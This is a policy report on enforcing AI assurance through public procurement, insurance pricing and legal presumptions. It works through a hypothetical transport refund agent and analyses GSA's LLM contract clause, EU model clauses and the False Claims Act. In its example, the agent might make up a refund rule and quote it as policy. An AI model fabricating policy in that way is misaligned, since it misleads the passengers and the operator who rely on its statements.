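# Using procurement, insurance pricing and regulatory presumptions to make AI assurance enforceable

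## What AI assurance is and what would make it enforceable

AI assurance means producing and checking evidence that an AI system, and the organisation running it, meet stated safety requirements. *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, a white paper from the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes it as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy AI systems are. The closest familiar comparison is the financial audit, in which an outside accountant examines a company's books and gives an opinion that investors can rely on. The law requires most large companies to hire a financial auditor, but most AI assurance is voluntary, and an organisation that skips it often faces no consequences.

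Three instruments could penalize skipping AI assurance. Public buyers can refuse to buy an AI system that comes without assurance evidence. Insurers can charge more to cover such a system, or decline to cover it. Courts and regulators can presume facts unfavorable to a party that fails to produce evidence it should have.

### The evidence a refund agent could have

Suppose a company runs customer service for several public transport authorities. Its AI agent reads a passenger's booking, applies the refund rules and can pay out up to £200 without staff approval. The language model comes from an AI developer. The agent can make mundane but expensive mistakes, such as paying a fraudster who has learned which story works, refusing a valid claim, or making up a refund rule and quoting it as policy. The company is the operator, meaning the organisation answerable for an AI system in use. Laws often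 split that role between the developer, which makes the system, and the deployer, which puts it to use, as the company does here.

Before launch, the company or the developer can run the agent through a few thousand scripted conversations, honest and fraudulent, and count the wrong payments and wrong refusals. After launch, software can log every conversation, every payment and the version of the model behind it. When staff notice a failure, they can write an incident record that says what happened, how many passengers it affected and what they changed. All of this evidence comes from people with a stake in what it shows. The company's own compliance department can check it, and may do so well, but a transport authority has no particular reason to trust the result. This is why an assurer, a person or body that is ideally independent, checks the evidence and writes an audit report.

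*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes an assurance report modelled on accounting practice, with four ratings. The lowest means that the assurer did not get enough access to perform the evaluation. The second means that access was adequate but the system fell short of baseline industry expectations. The third means that the system meets the baseline, and the highest means that it follows best practice. DSSG's *assurance report template*, which accompanies the framework, has one rating for the system overall and another for each stage of its life cycle. If a company withheld its logs, the assurer could still rate testing but would have to give monitoring the lowest rating, so anyone who read the report would see the refusal.

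The logs matter because test results are a poor guide to how a system performs in use. *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, by the assurance firm Resaro, gives the example of a medical transcription tool that developers test on clean studio audio but that must then handle accents, background noise and interrupted sentences. Similarly, passengers will make requests of a refund agent that its tests didn't cover. Yet Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, an account of a 2026 workshop that Partnership on AI co-hosted, reports that customers request monitoring after deployment less than any other assurance service.

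Writers use "audit" and "assurance" in conflicting ways. *What boards should demand from AI* (Legara, 2026) defines assurance as the formal opinion given at the end of an audit. Kim and colleagues instead treat an audit as one component of assurance. In their usage, an audit examines outcomes, mostly after deployment, while assurance also covers the process behind those outcomes and continues throughout the system's life. The broader definition is more useful for enforcement because a buyer, an underwriter or a judge may want the logs and incident records as well as an auditor's opinion of them.

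### System evidence and organisation evidence

Besides test results and logs, which concern the agent, there is evidence about how the company manages it. This evidence covers whether anyone has written down who may raise the £200 limit, whether a named person reads the incident records, and whether staff rerun the tests when the developer updates the model. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems published in 2023, deals with such matters. A company can be certified against it, and Legara notes that since July 2025 a companion standard has set out the competence that certifying bodies need. A certificate would show that the company manages AI risk in an orderly way, but not how often the agent pays the wrong person.

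Governance maturity is how fully an organisation has set up, follows and documents its processes for managing AI risk. Kim and colleagues use a matrix with four levels (lagging, basic, intermediate, industry-leading) and apply it to every stage from the decision to build through to monitoring. Each item gets separate grades for process and outcome, because a diligent team can do well on process and still get a bad outcome. On organisational feasibility, for example, a team is lagging on process if it never considered how people do the task today, and the system is lagging on outcome if the old way of working beats it on every relevant dimension.

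It is still unclear how well maturity indicates safety. Kim and colleagues say they do not try to establish a causal link, and rely on the widely accepted premise that governance shapes how systems behave. They collected no data on model performance in their two pilots, on a document-tagging tool in a private firm and a housing-assistance tool in a public agency, so the pilots cannot answer the question. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) object in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that a record of the steps an organisation took does not show what those steps achieved.

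*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), however, warns of "abstraction errors", in which people treat the test of one component as if it measured the risk of the whole organisation. It also warns that audit findings about a system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the model, the surrounding software and the users change. Last month's test of the refund agent is useful today only if the company retests regularly. A buyer or insurer therefore needs evidence about both the system and the company, because rewarding the company's maturity alone may mean paying for paperwork.

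### What "enforceable" means

Assurance is enforceable against an operator when somebody can detect that evidence is missing, has the authority to impose a loss for it, and has a reason to do so. The loss can be a fine, a lost contract, a higher premium or a lost lawsuit. Different people can meet these conditions, but an assurer who detects a gap must report it to someone who can act on it.

Each condition can fail while the others hold. A passenger whom the agent wrongly refused has a strong reason to act but cannot see the logs. A journalist may find out that the company never tested the agent, and can embarrass it, but cannot cancel its contract. A purchasing manager at the transport authority can see that the bid contains no audit report and has the power to reject it, but may accept it anyway because the price is low and nobody will blame her if the agent misbehaves. This last failure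 is the easiest to overlook because everything needed for enforcement appears to be in place.

US insurance supervision is a current example of regulators having both the means to detect problems and the authority to act on them. In November 2026 a working group of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body through which US state insurance regulators coordinate, circulated a new draft of the question sheets that examiners can use to ask insurers about their AI. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) reports that the sheets pair questions with requests for supporting documents, so that examiners can check management's account against evidence. The sheets are optional, however, and examiners need some other reason to press insurers for answers.

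A voluntary pledge typically lacks authority. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety frameworks of 12 AI developers, including on "assurance processes", a term it reserves for measures against losing control of a model. OpenAI scored highest on these, at 30%, and nine of the twelve scored 10% or below. None gave evidence that its measures met its own thresholds. Detection worked well enough here, since outsiders found the gaps by reading the documents, but a pledge gives its readers no power to impose a loss. Internal commitments are no firmer. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team and Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division.

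A direct legal mandate backed by fines supplies authority from the start. The EU's AI Act provides for compulsory conformity assessments of high-risk systems, and Illinois has an audit mandate. Detection and motive still depend on the enforcing agency's staff, its budget and the politicians who oversee it. *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (Wahl, 2026) adds that a mandate works only where there are agreed standards for assessing a system, and that regulation will not reach every use of AI. Procurement, insurance pricing and regulatory presumptions fall between a pledge and a mandate. They use powers that someone already holds or can readily acquire: a buyer's freedom to choose suppliers, an insurer's freedom to set prices, and a tribunal's control over questions of proof.

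### The operator's decision rule

From the company's side the matter is arithmetic. Independent assurance costs an assurer's fee, staff hours, perhaps a later launch, and some risk in showing confidential material to outsiders. Call the total C. A company that cares only about profit buys assurance when

C < S + P + L

where S is the profit on sales it would otherwise lose, P is the insurance premium it saves, and L is the reduction in its expected liability, meaning the compensation and legal costs it expects to bear itself. A procurement requirement (a condition that a buyer sets for bidding, for winning or for performing a contract) supplies S. Insurance pricing supplies P. A presumption against operators without evidence supplies L. If all three terms are zero, the company buys nothing, however cheap assurance becomes.

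Without intervention, S tends to be small. Papakonstantinou and colleagues explain this with the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". Buyers who cannot tell a careful supplier from a less careful one that makes the same claims discount both suppliers' claims equally, so the careful supplier cannot charge for the testing it has paid for. Brundage and colleagues describe the same adverse selection among developers of the most advanced models, where less cautious firms can make similar claims at lower cost. According to Resaro, a car dealer who declines to give a stopping distance loses the customer at once, while an AI vendor who declines to give the equivalent keeps the sale. Investors are little better than buyers at judging suppliers. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI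 practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

Without a presumption, the liability term can be negative, meaning that assurance can increase a company's expected liability. Expected liability is p × q × D, where p is the chance that somebody brings a claim, q is the chance of losing it, and D is the cost of losing. Assurance that finds faults and leads the company to repair them lowers p, but assurance can also raise q. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that a firm that documents its system's limitations shows plaintiffs and regulators its weaknesses, and a risk that it recorded but never fixed can hurt it more than one it never acknowledged. A company that documents its risks honestly may therefore face a higher q than a rival with no documentation. A presumption corrects this by raising q for the rival.

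P and L overlap in this rule. If an insurer pays the claims, most of the fall in expected liability goes to the insurer and reaches the company only as a lower premium, so counting the full amount in both terms would count the same money twice. The rule also predicts only that the company will buy the cheapest evidence that changes the terms. A transport authority that accepts any certificate will mostly receive cheap ones, and Kim and colleagues raise this sort of performative compliance as a concern about their own framework.

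### Governance through markets

In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) proposed four mechanisms through which private incentives could do some of the work of regulation: insurance, auditing, procurement standards and investors' due diligence. They argue that mechanisms which direct money enforce themselves, since a supplier that fails the buyer's standard loses the sale without any inspector. They place the idea alongside an earlier proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which private regulators compete to sell their services to the firms they oversee.

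Tomei and colleagues value an AI investment as E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the spread of possible outcomes, and λ is the investor's dislike of uncertainty. Evidence that narrows the spread raises the project's value even if the expected return stays the same, so firms have a commercial motive to produce it. The argument is limited because, as they acknowledge, E(X) counts private returns and leaves out harm to others unless somebody adds it. For example, it omits a hundred passengers who each lose a £20 refund and never complain. Liability can make the company bear some of that harm, so a regulatory presumption belongs beside procurement and insurance, although it is not among the four mechanisms Tomei and colleagues describe. They do not claim that market forces alone can protect society, and all four of their mechanisms depend on standardised disclosure.

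### Why demand for independent assurance is weak

Five years ago, the UK government put "generating demand for assurance" first among six priorities for the field. Demand is still low. Partnership on AI's 2026 study *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* found that regulation, liability and market expectations drive demand, but that none is yet strong enough. The study treats insurance separately from these three drivers.

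Wahl, who works for the AI insurer Armilla, lists the study's five barriers. Many organisations do not know what can go wrong with AI. Many that do know are unaware that anyone sells independent assurance. Fragmented regulation encourages firms to wait. Developers fear that giving assurers access will expose their models and documents, and large developers have their own testing teams. In the decision rule, the fear of exposure raises C, and an in-house team is a cheaper substitute. The first two barriers differ because an operator that does not know about a risk cannot weigh it. A tender condition has an advantage over a possible lawsuit in raising awareness, because a bidder who reads it learns both that assurance exists and what they will lose by going without it.

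Kim and colleagues interviewed six experts in assurance, auditing or governance. One, a lawyer at a car manufacturer, could not imagine any organisation from past experience submitting to a third-party assessment. They conclude that the incentives "are not currently present", even though assurance can help firms find mistakes early, a benefit that does not depend on procurement, insurance or regulation. In their pilot on a document-tagging tool, the firm had built the tool without adequately consulting its intended users, and never deployed it. A briefing from Imperial College London reports that confusion over what assurers offer, barriers to sharing information, lack of funds and slow procurement limit demand in British defence and security, even though errors there have serious consequences and officials want independent testing. Practitioners told the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British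 research body, that firms had too little incentive to adopt assurance without regulation and liability rules, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace*.

At the Glasgow workshop that Pratt describes, 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in the field. Of 76 respondents asked for the most promising remedies, 46% chose legislation and 41% chose greater transparency through registers of AI uses and incident reporting. Insurance and legal safe harbours, which protect a party that can show specified evidence of care, were less popular. Pratt suggests people may understand these less well or think them less effective. The respondents were attending a summit on AI standards, so the poll is a poor guide to what would motivate a transport company.

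Partnership on AI's study concludes that insurance "is not a ready-made lever to promote assurance uptake". To charge careful operators less, an insurer must first be able to measure care, which requires the standards, methods and trusted assurers whose absence is the original problem. Insurance also mainly addresses legal liability, so it leaves out harms for which nobody can sue. Wahl adds that most existing policies are "silent" on AI, neither including nor excluding it, so many operators pay a premium that does not depend on their AI governance. Armilla would profit from a more optimistic account, and one of its executives took part in the workshop behind the study, so Wahl's agreement that the tools for measuring AI risk are still maturing carries some weight. Partnership on AI expects insurance and assurance to reinforce each other eventually. A public buyer has a simpler task than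 an insurer because it can ask for test results and an audit report without first putting a price on the risk.

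## How public buyers can require assurance

A public buyer can demand assurance evidence when a supplier asks to bid, when officials score the bids, when the parties agree the contract, when the supplier delivers the system, and while the system is in use. The available evidence changes along the way. A company can show a certificate before it has built anything for the buyer, but logs of a refund agent's conversations with passengers become available only once the agent is in use.

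### From the invitation to bid to everyday use

An English transport authority inviting bids for the refund agent can require evidence about the bidder's organisation, such as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a written procedure for handling incidents, as a condition of bidding. A purchasing officer with no knowledge of AI can check for either one. Bidders without the required evidence are excluded, which can shut out small firms that would do the job well. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 therefore allows only conditions that are a proportionate way of establishing that a supplier can perform the contract, and a buyer that names a qualification must accept an equivalent.

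Scoring is gentler because a bidder that sends no evidence of assurance loses marks but can still win. The authority awards marks for assurance alongside price and quality, and a panel of officials, ideally with a technical adviser, reads each bidder's evidence. Suppose price carries 60 marks, quality 30 and assurance 10. The cheapest bid gets all 60 price marks, and any other bid gets 60 × (lowest price ÷ its own price). The company bids £500,000 and earns 9 marks for a good audit report, while a rival bids £420,000 and sends no evidence. If both earn 24 for quality, the company scores 50.4 + 24 + 9 = 83.4 and the rival scores 60 + 24 + 0 = 84. The rival wins because its bid is 16% lower, and under this formula a 15% price cut is enough to offset nine marks. The authority could prevent this by rejecting any bid that scores below, say, 5 out of 10 on assurance.

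Contract terms create duties that last beyond the award. The authority can require the company to keep its logs for a year, rerun its tests after every model update, give an assurer access, and impose the same duties on the model's developer (a flow-down). The authority's contract manager checks that the company complies. A missing test report is then a breach of contract. If the contract names no remedy, however, the authority may have to prove its financial loss, which is hard when only a report is missing. Holding back part of each payment until the report arrives is simpler.

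At delivery, the authority can refuse to accept or pay for an agent that fails a test. The authority's technical staff, or an assurer, should run the test on cases that the company has not seen. The number of cases they need depends on the error rate they want to rule out. If the agent wrongly pays a fraction r of fraudulent claims, the chance that it makes no wrong payments on n independent fraudulent claims is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that r is below 0.5%, the authority needs 0.995ⁿ to be at most 0.05, so the agent must make no wrong payments on 598 fraudulent claims. A sales demonstration with 20 fraudulent claims would show very little, since an agent that wrongly pays one in ten would still have a 12% chance of making no wrong payments.

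Once the agent is in use, the proof is in logs, incident records and repeat tests, which the contract manager must read or pay an assurer to read. Penalties are awkward to impose at this stage because passengers rely on the agent and the authority may no longer have the staff to replace it. A deduction from the monthly payment, or a cut in the £200 limit on automatic refunds, is a more believable threat than termination because the authority can carry it out without losing the agent.

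### The US government's terms for language models

US federal agencies buy AI under the general instructions in memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Officials should, where practicable, test the systems on offer while they evaluate bids. Their contracts should let the agency test and monitor a system over time and bar the supplier from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment and monitor it afterwards. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Both memoranda bind agencies rather than suppliers, so a supplier has to provide only the evidence that officials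 require in the contract.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing for much of the federal government, issued standard terms for large language models on September 28, 2026, in clause GSAR 552.239-7001. The clause took effect on October 19. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, it applies to new GSA solicitations from that date, and contracting officers can add it to existing contracts. GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its ordinary regulations. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes the deviation as policy until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking.

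According to a legal analysis on Mondaq (2026), the scope test has two parts. The government must be buying a system in which a language model is a "material feature", and government data must go directly into the model or come out of it. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists chatbots, agentic systems and document tools among the products covered. A federal version of the refund agent would easily pass both parts.

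The clause is titled "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", and many of its terms only safeguard data. Others give the agency some evidence about safety, which here means that the system works correctly and people can control it.

| Term | What the contractor must do or allow | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight and traceability | Give the agency commercially reasonable means to oversee the system, intervene and trace what it did | Safety |
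| Audit trail | Provide a summary of the steps the system records | Safety |
| Weaker safeguards or performance | Tell the agency within 7 calendar days | Safety |
| New or replacement model | Give 30 calendar days' written notice | Safety, because the agency can retest |
| Government assessments | Allow automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors | Safety, and political content |
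| Material violation of the clause | Tell the agency within 72 hours of actually knowing | Depends on the term violated |
| Security incident | Report within 72 hours of discovery, then daily | Data |
| Flow-down | Bind subcontractors that handle government data | Mostly data |
| Storage, training and deletion | Keep data separate, do not train on it without permission, delete it at the end | Data |

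None of the reported terms requires a contractor to hire an assurer or to submit safety test results before it wins the contract. The clause mostly lets the agency gather its own evidence.

The audit trail is the most useful of these. When a system retrieves documents, reasons in stages or acts as an agent, the contractor must supply a summary of the recorded steps. MeriTalk reports that the summary must be available in the user interface, if there is one, and through a documented programming interface that also gives access to an administrative audit trail. An official could see that the refund agent looked up a booking, applied a particular rule and paid £80. The clause does not require the contractor to explain the model's internal reasoning. Mondaq notes that "Data Outputs", one of the two kinds of government data, excludes metadata and logs. The agency's right to retrieve its data at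 the end of a contract may therefore not cover all the records an assurer would want, so a careful official would copy the audit trail before the contract ends.

An audit trail does not prove that human oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) discusses the same difficulty under the EU's AI Act. Checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while experiments with the people who oversee a system take a lot of resources. For the refund agent, a checklist would confirm that staff have a button to reverse a payment. In an experiment, testers would plant wrong payments among real ones and count how many the staff reversed. Under a standard of "commercially reasonable means", a contractor can plausibly argue that it only has to provide the button.

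The two 72-hour notices cover data security and violations of the clause, rather than safety in general. The first applies to incidents that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) says the contractor must also preserve evidence of such an incident for 90 days. This notice would probably not apply if the agent paid 40 fraudsters because it accepted their false stories, with no breach of security. The second applies to material violations of the clause itself, but the 72 hours start only when the contractor has "actual knowledge", so a contractor that never looks for violations may never have to report one. The seven-day notice is closer to what an assurer would want, because it covers changes that weaken safety guardrails, increase bias or degrade performance. But the contractor still has to notice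 the change, which in practice means rerunning its tests.

Under the flow-down requirement, a contractor must pass on the relevant duties to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the system, but only to the extent that they handle government data. FedScoop quotes Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia, who argued over the summer that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Tying duties to data is sensible for confidentiality but leaves a gap for safety. If the developer hosts the model and the agency's prompts pass through its servers, the duties reach the developer. If the contractor runs a copy of the model on its own servers, the developer never sees government data and the duties may not reach it, although it still knows more than anyone about how the model was likely to fail. The contractor must also use best efforts to vet its subcontractors.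 Legal 500 notes that the contractor can show it has done so with the subcontractors' attestations (signed statements of compliance) and existing audit or certification material, so an assurer's report has some value even though the clause does not require one.

The government's right to run its own automated assessments goes further than any of the notices because it does not depend on the contractor's honesty, but an agency without the staff to use it will learn nothing. The criteria are also vague. They include any factor the government chooses, as well as "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that she did not know exactly what that phrase meant (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Contractors must also supply documentation and testing methods tied to "unbiased AI principles" on request, although GSA has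 removed the list of principles from the clause. A contractor cannot prepare evidence for a standard that an official will define later, as it can for wrong refunds, where everyone can agree on what counts as wrong. Such a standard also leaves room for an official to punish a supplier for its politics. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology still sees some risk of this, but considers the final wording much less open to abuse than GSA's first proposal.

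If a contractor falls short, the agency can suspend use of the model at any time, without waiting for a court or an auditor, and can terminate the contract for cause. The contractor may then have to pay the cost of decommissioning the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order (up to $100,000 on a $400,000 order). A separate GSA rule on supply-chain risk adds intermediate steps. Where officers cannot mitigate a risk, GSA's *Upcoming RGO Acquisition Changes* (2026) allows them to remove a specific product or decline to extend a contract. GSA has ample authority, and the threat of losing a contract makes S, the profit at stake in the contractor's decision rule, large. Whether S leads to more safety testing depends on how often officials use the terms that concern safety.

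### When a false statement costs more than the contract

A contractor can lose its order if evidence is missing, but it can lose far more by submitting false evidence, which can make it liable under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the federal government. If four conditions are met, the contractor owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim.

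Liability first requires a claim for federal money, which can be an ordinary invoice. The claim must also be false or fraudulent. It can be false on its face, rest on a false record such as an invented test report, or mislead by omission. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the US Supreme Court held that a contractor can be liable if its claim makes specific statements about what it supplied but omits that it broke an important requirement.

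The contractor must act knowingly, which covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. An honest mistake or ordinary carelessness is not enough. The falsehood must also be material, meaning that it could naturally influence the government's decision to pay. The Court called this test "demanding" in *Escobar*. Labeling a requirement as a condition of payment in the contract does not settle whether a violation is material. If the government knew of the violation and paid in full anyway, that is strong evidence that the violation was not material.

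Suppose the company sells its agent to a federal agency for $50,000 a month. Its contract requires it to rerun the fraud tests after each model update. Each invoice states that it has done so, but it stopped testing in January to save money. If a court finds that the untested service was worth $200,000 less over the year than the agency paid, the company owes three times that, or $600,000, in damages. It also owes a penalty for each claim, which in 2025 was between $14,308 and $28,619, so twelve invoices would add between about $172,000 and $343,000. Private citizens, often employees, can bring such a case on the government's behalf and keep between 15% and 30% of what it recovers, so an engineer who knows that the tests stopped has a financial reason to report it.

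The Act penalises only false claims about evidence, though, so it does not reach a bidder that offers no test results and promises none. A contractor that promised only "reasonable efforts" is also hard to hold liable, since almost any activity can pass for an effort. GSA's clause relies heavily on such wording, which weakens the threat of liability. A specific statement, such as "we ran these 598 cases on this version on this date", would give the clearest case for liability if it were false. Officials also have to treat the tests as important. If an agency learns in March that the tests have stopped and keeps paying until December, it damages its own case on materiality.

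### European clauses and British guidance

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI come from a community of public buyers supported by the European Commission, and the current version dates from March 2025. Public bodies can include them in contracts but don't have to. The clauses have a full version for systems the AI Act treats as high-risk and a light version for other systems. The refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk list, so an authority in the EU would start from the light version and could add stricter terms from the full one.

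The full version comes much closer than GSA's clause to demanding assurance, because it requires evidence about the system itself and not only the data that passes through it. Before delivery, the supplier must have a risk management system in place for the product. It must hand over technical documentation and instructions for use, make sure the AI system keeps logs automatically, build in means of human oversight, and achieve suitable levels of accuracy and robustness. It must help the public body explain individual decisions to the people they affect, so a passenger who lost a refund could learn why. It must also cooperate when the public body has its compliance audited.

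The model clauses are weaker on the consequences of a breach because they leave liability, payment and acceptance to the main contract. A buyer that copies them without adding a remedy may have no usable penalty when a supplier breaches them, as in the example of the missing test report.

The UK government's *Guidelines for AI Procurement* (2020) advise officials on how to buy AI and mostly leave the wording of contracts to them. The guidelines say a buyer should bring technical, legal and commercial staff together from the start, assess its own data before inviting bids, and begin an AI impact assessment early. It should also treat explainability as a design criterion and plan for testing throughout the system's life. Because the advice is addressed to officials, a supplier can ignore it without penalty unless an official makes it a condition of the purchase.

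The penalties come from general purchasing law. Under the Procurement Act 2023, a buyer can exclude a supplier from new tenders if the supplier's breach of an earlier public contract led to termination or damages. For most contracts worth more than £5 million, the buyer must set and publish at least three performance indicators and assess the supplier against them at least once a year. A transport authority could use the rate of wrong refusals as one indicator. The £500,000 refund contract is far below that threshold, so its buyer would not be required to set any. English law has no equivalent of the False Claims Act's tripled damages and private suits. A buyer that relied on a false test report would generally sue for misrepresentation or breach of contract.

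An authority could sensibly combine the two by taking the EU's wording on documentation, logs and audits and adding its own scoring threshold and payment deductions. GSA's clause has more concrete deadlines than either, set in hours and days, so a contract manager can tell exactly when a supplier is late.

### Resellers, free trials and incidental AI

A procurement requirement, whether it applies to bidding for, winning or performing a contract, is easy to recognise when a developer sells its own model for a fee, but other arrangements fit the definition less clearly.

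Under GSA's clause, a contractor that resells a model it does not control remains responsible, even though, as Legal 500 points out, it may depend on the model's provider for news of changes and incidents. The contractor must give the agency 30 days' notice before replacing the model. If the developer gives the contractor exactly 30 days' notice, the contractor has to pass it on the same day, before testing anything. To test the new model for two weeks first, it needs 44 days' notice, which a small reseller has little power to get. The clause makes some allowance by setting separate rules for emergencies. When a provider retires a model, the contractor has five business days from the provider's notice to tell the agency, and must make best efforts to offer the successor.

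The procurement requirement obliges the reseller to provide evidence, some of which it does not hold. How far this excuses the reseller depends on the kind of evidence. It needs the developer to tell it what data the model was trained on, but it can run 598 fraudulent refund claims through the finished agent without help. A buyer can reasonably require every vendor to provide the evidence it can produce itself. The buyer can then score any evidence that depends on the developer, or prefer vendors whose developers cooperate.

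Assurance is harder to enforce for free and trial services. MeriTalk (2026) reports that GSA made a deal in October 2026 under which a supplier called US AI offers agencies $1 pilot projects until September 2028. Price is not part of GSA's scope test, so the clause can cover a $1 pilot like any other purchase. But the financial threats shrink with the price. A quarter of a $1 order is 25 cents, and triple damages on a false claim for $1 come to $3, although the penalty for each claim would still apply. The supplier mainly stands to lose the paid contract it hopes will follow, so the agency's best chance to demand evidence is before the pilot ends, while the supplier is still seeking that contract.

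Using a free service may not involve a purchase. If a member of staff at the transport authority pastes passengers' complaints into a free chatbot, there has been no bidding and the vendor's standard terms apply. The Procurement Act covers contracts "for pecuniary interest" above certain values, so it usually won't cover a free trial. The authority still needs a rule against the practice, such as barring staff from putting passengers' data into any tool that it has not assessed. Such a rule would be a condition on use, which falls outside the definition of a procurement requirement. The vendor may still care about the rule, because it could lose access to several thousand public employees who might become paying users.

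Assurance requirements can exempt products in which AI is incidental. Unless the contracting officer specifies otherwise, GSA's "self-deleting" clause drops out of the contract when the model is merely ancillary to the product, or when the contractor uses it only for internal work that the government is not buying. M-25-22 likewise excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors and map navigation. Some such limit is necessary, because an agency would otherwise need assurance evidence for the spelling checker in every office program it buys.

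A product can start to need assurance after the purchase. Suppose the transport authority buys a complaints database that uses a language model to tidy up staff notes. Because the model is incidental, no official asks for evidence about it. A year later, an update lets the same model recommend which passengers should get a refund, and busy staff begin to accept whatever it recommends. The database now does much of what the refund agent does, under a contract with no assurance terms. M-25-22 addresses part of this problem by advising agencies to have vendors notify them before adding new AI features. A notice only helps if the buyer then reconsiders whether the product needs assurance, so the buyer should also reserve the right to demand test results before it switches on a new feature, even when the AI in the original product was too minor to assess.

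## What purchasing rules have achieved and where they fail

A procurement requirement binds only companies that sell to government, but many people hope it will also change what everyone else can buy. Whether it does depends on four conditions. The government must be a big enough customer that suppliers would rather comply than lose its business. It must check that they comply. Suppliers must find it cheaper to sell one compliant product to everybody than to keep a second version for private customers. And the rule must last long enough for suppliers to recover what they spend on meeting it.

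A supplier will extend one buyer's requirement to its other customers if doing so costs less than keeping a separate version for them. Suppose the refund company also sells its agent to 90 private firms. Extending a testing requirement to them costs almost nothing because one round of tests covers every copy of the same version, so the firms get a tested agent without asking for it. Storing a year of logs might cost £1,000 per firm, or £90,000 in all, while a switch that turns logging off might cost £5,000 a year to maintain. The company would then keep logs only for the transport authorities. A requirement is therefore likely to spread if it improves the shared product, but unlikely to spread if the supplier can switch it off for each customer, which is often easy with software.

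### Green buildings in California

Some of the best evidence that purchasing rules have effects beyond government comes from construction. LEED is a rating scheme for green buildings, run by the non-profit US Green Building Council. By 2008, 40 Californian cities had a green building policy, and most of these policies required new public buildings to meet a standard, usually LEED. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied whether private developers also adopted the standard in cities whose policies covered only public buildings.

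Cities with such policies tend to be larger, richer and greener than others, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Simcoe and Toffel matched 26 of them to 180 cities without a policy that had similar populations and similar shares of Toyota Prius cars, a rough measure of residents' environmental preferences. Between 2001 and 2008, cities with a policy had about 2.1 more private LEED registrations per year than their matches, which they describe as a 30% increase. Registrations were also 12% higher in cities that had no policy but bordered a city with one. It is unlikely that planning officials in these neighbouring cities caused the increase by favouring green projects, since their cities had not adopted a policy.

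The likelier explanation is that the policies broke a deadlock. Developers hesitate to plan a LEED building if few local architects know the standard, and architects hesitate to learn it until developers ask. A city that requires LEED for its own buildings gives architects a reason to learn it. The number of professionals who passed the LEED exam rose by about 22% in cities with a policy, although this estimate is less statistically certain. The effect of the policies was no larger in greener cities, which is evidence against the idea that they merely publicised LEED to people who already wanted it. AI assurance faces a similar deadlock, since operators see few established assurers and assurers see few paying customers.

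When Simcoe and Toffel compare the same cities before and after they adopted a policy, the estimated effect in those cities is still positive but no longer statistically significant, while the estimate for neighbouring cities is significant. They also warn against applying the findings where government buys little or where suppliers gain little directly from complying. Government accounted for 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, and certified buildings earned 3% to 5% more rent. AI developers, by contrast, sell mostly to businesses and consumers, and there is little evidence that customers will pay more for an audited model. Simcoe and Toffel also counted LEED registrations rather than energy saved, and LEED mainly rewards design features. A purchasing rule for AI could likewise increase the number of audit reports without making refund agents more accurate.

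### Checking defence contractors' cybersecurity

The US Department of Defense is a big enough customer to dictate terms to many of its suppliers, but it has had difficulty checking that they comply. Contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military information must meet 110 security requirements in a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171. The department explained in the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) that it had relied on bidders' own statements of compliance, and that its assessors had checked some of them. The CMMC programme was meant to fix this in stages. Contractors would first assess themselves, and from November 10, 2026 many of those with sensitive information would need a certificate from an outside assessor.

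The earlier system had achieved little, judging by contractors' own scores. Scores range from −203 to 110, the score for meeting every requirement. In a survey by the compliance firm CyberSheath, the average self-assessed score was −25 in 2022, more than four years after the deadline for meeting the standard. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that the average had risen to +33 by 2025 and +51 by 2026, when only 1% of contractors considered themselves fully ready for an assessment. The rise suggests that the prospect of an outside check motivated contractors, although the survey has no comparison group and CyberSheath sells help with compliance.

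Outside assessors find problems that contractors miss or do not admit. In one survey reported by MeriTalk, 96% of contractors were confident that their self-attested score would hold up under review, but only 60% had a current score on file. In another survey reported by MeriTalk, only 63% of contractors that had gone through an outside assessment said they passed on the first attempt, even though nearly all had used an outside firm to help them prepare. Contractors that sought certification early were probably better prepared than most, so the failure rate across the industry could be higher.

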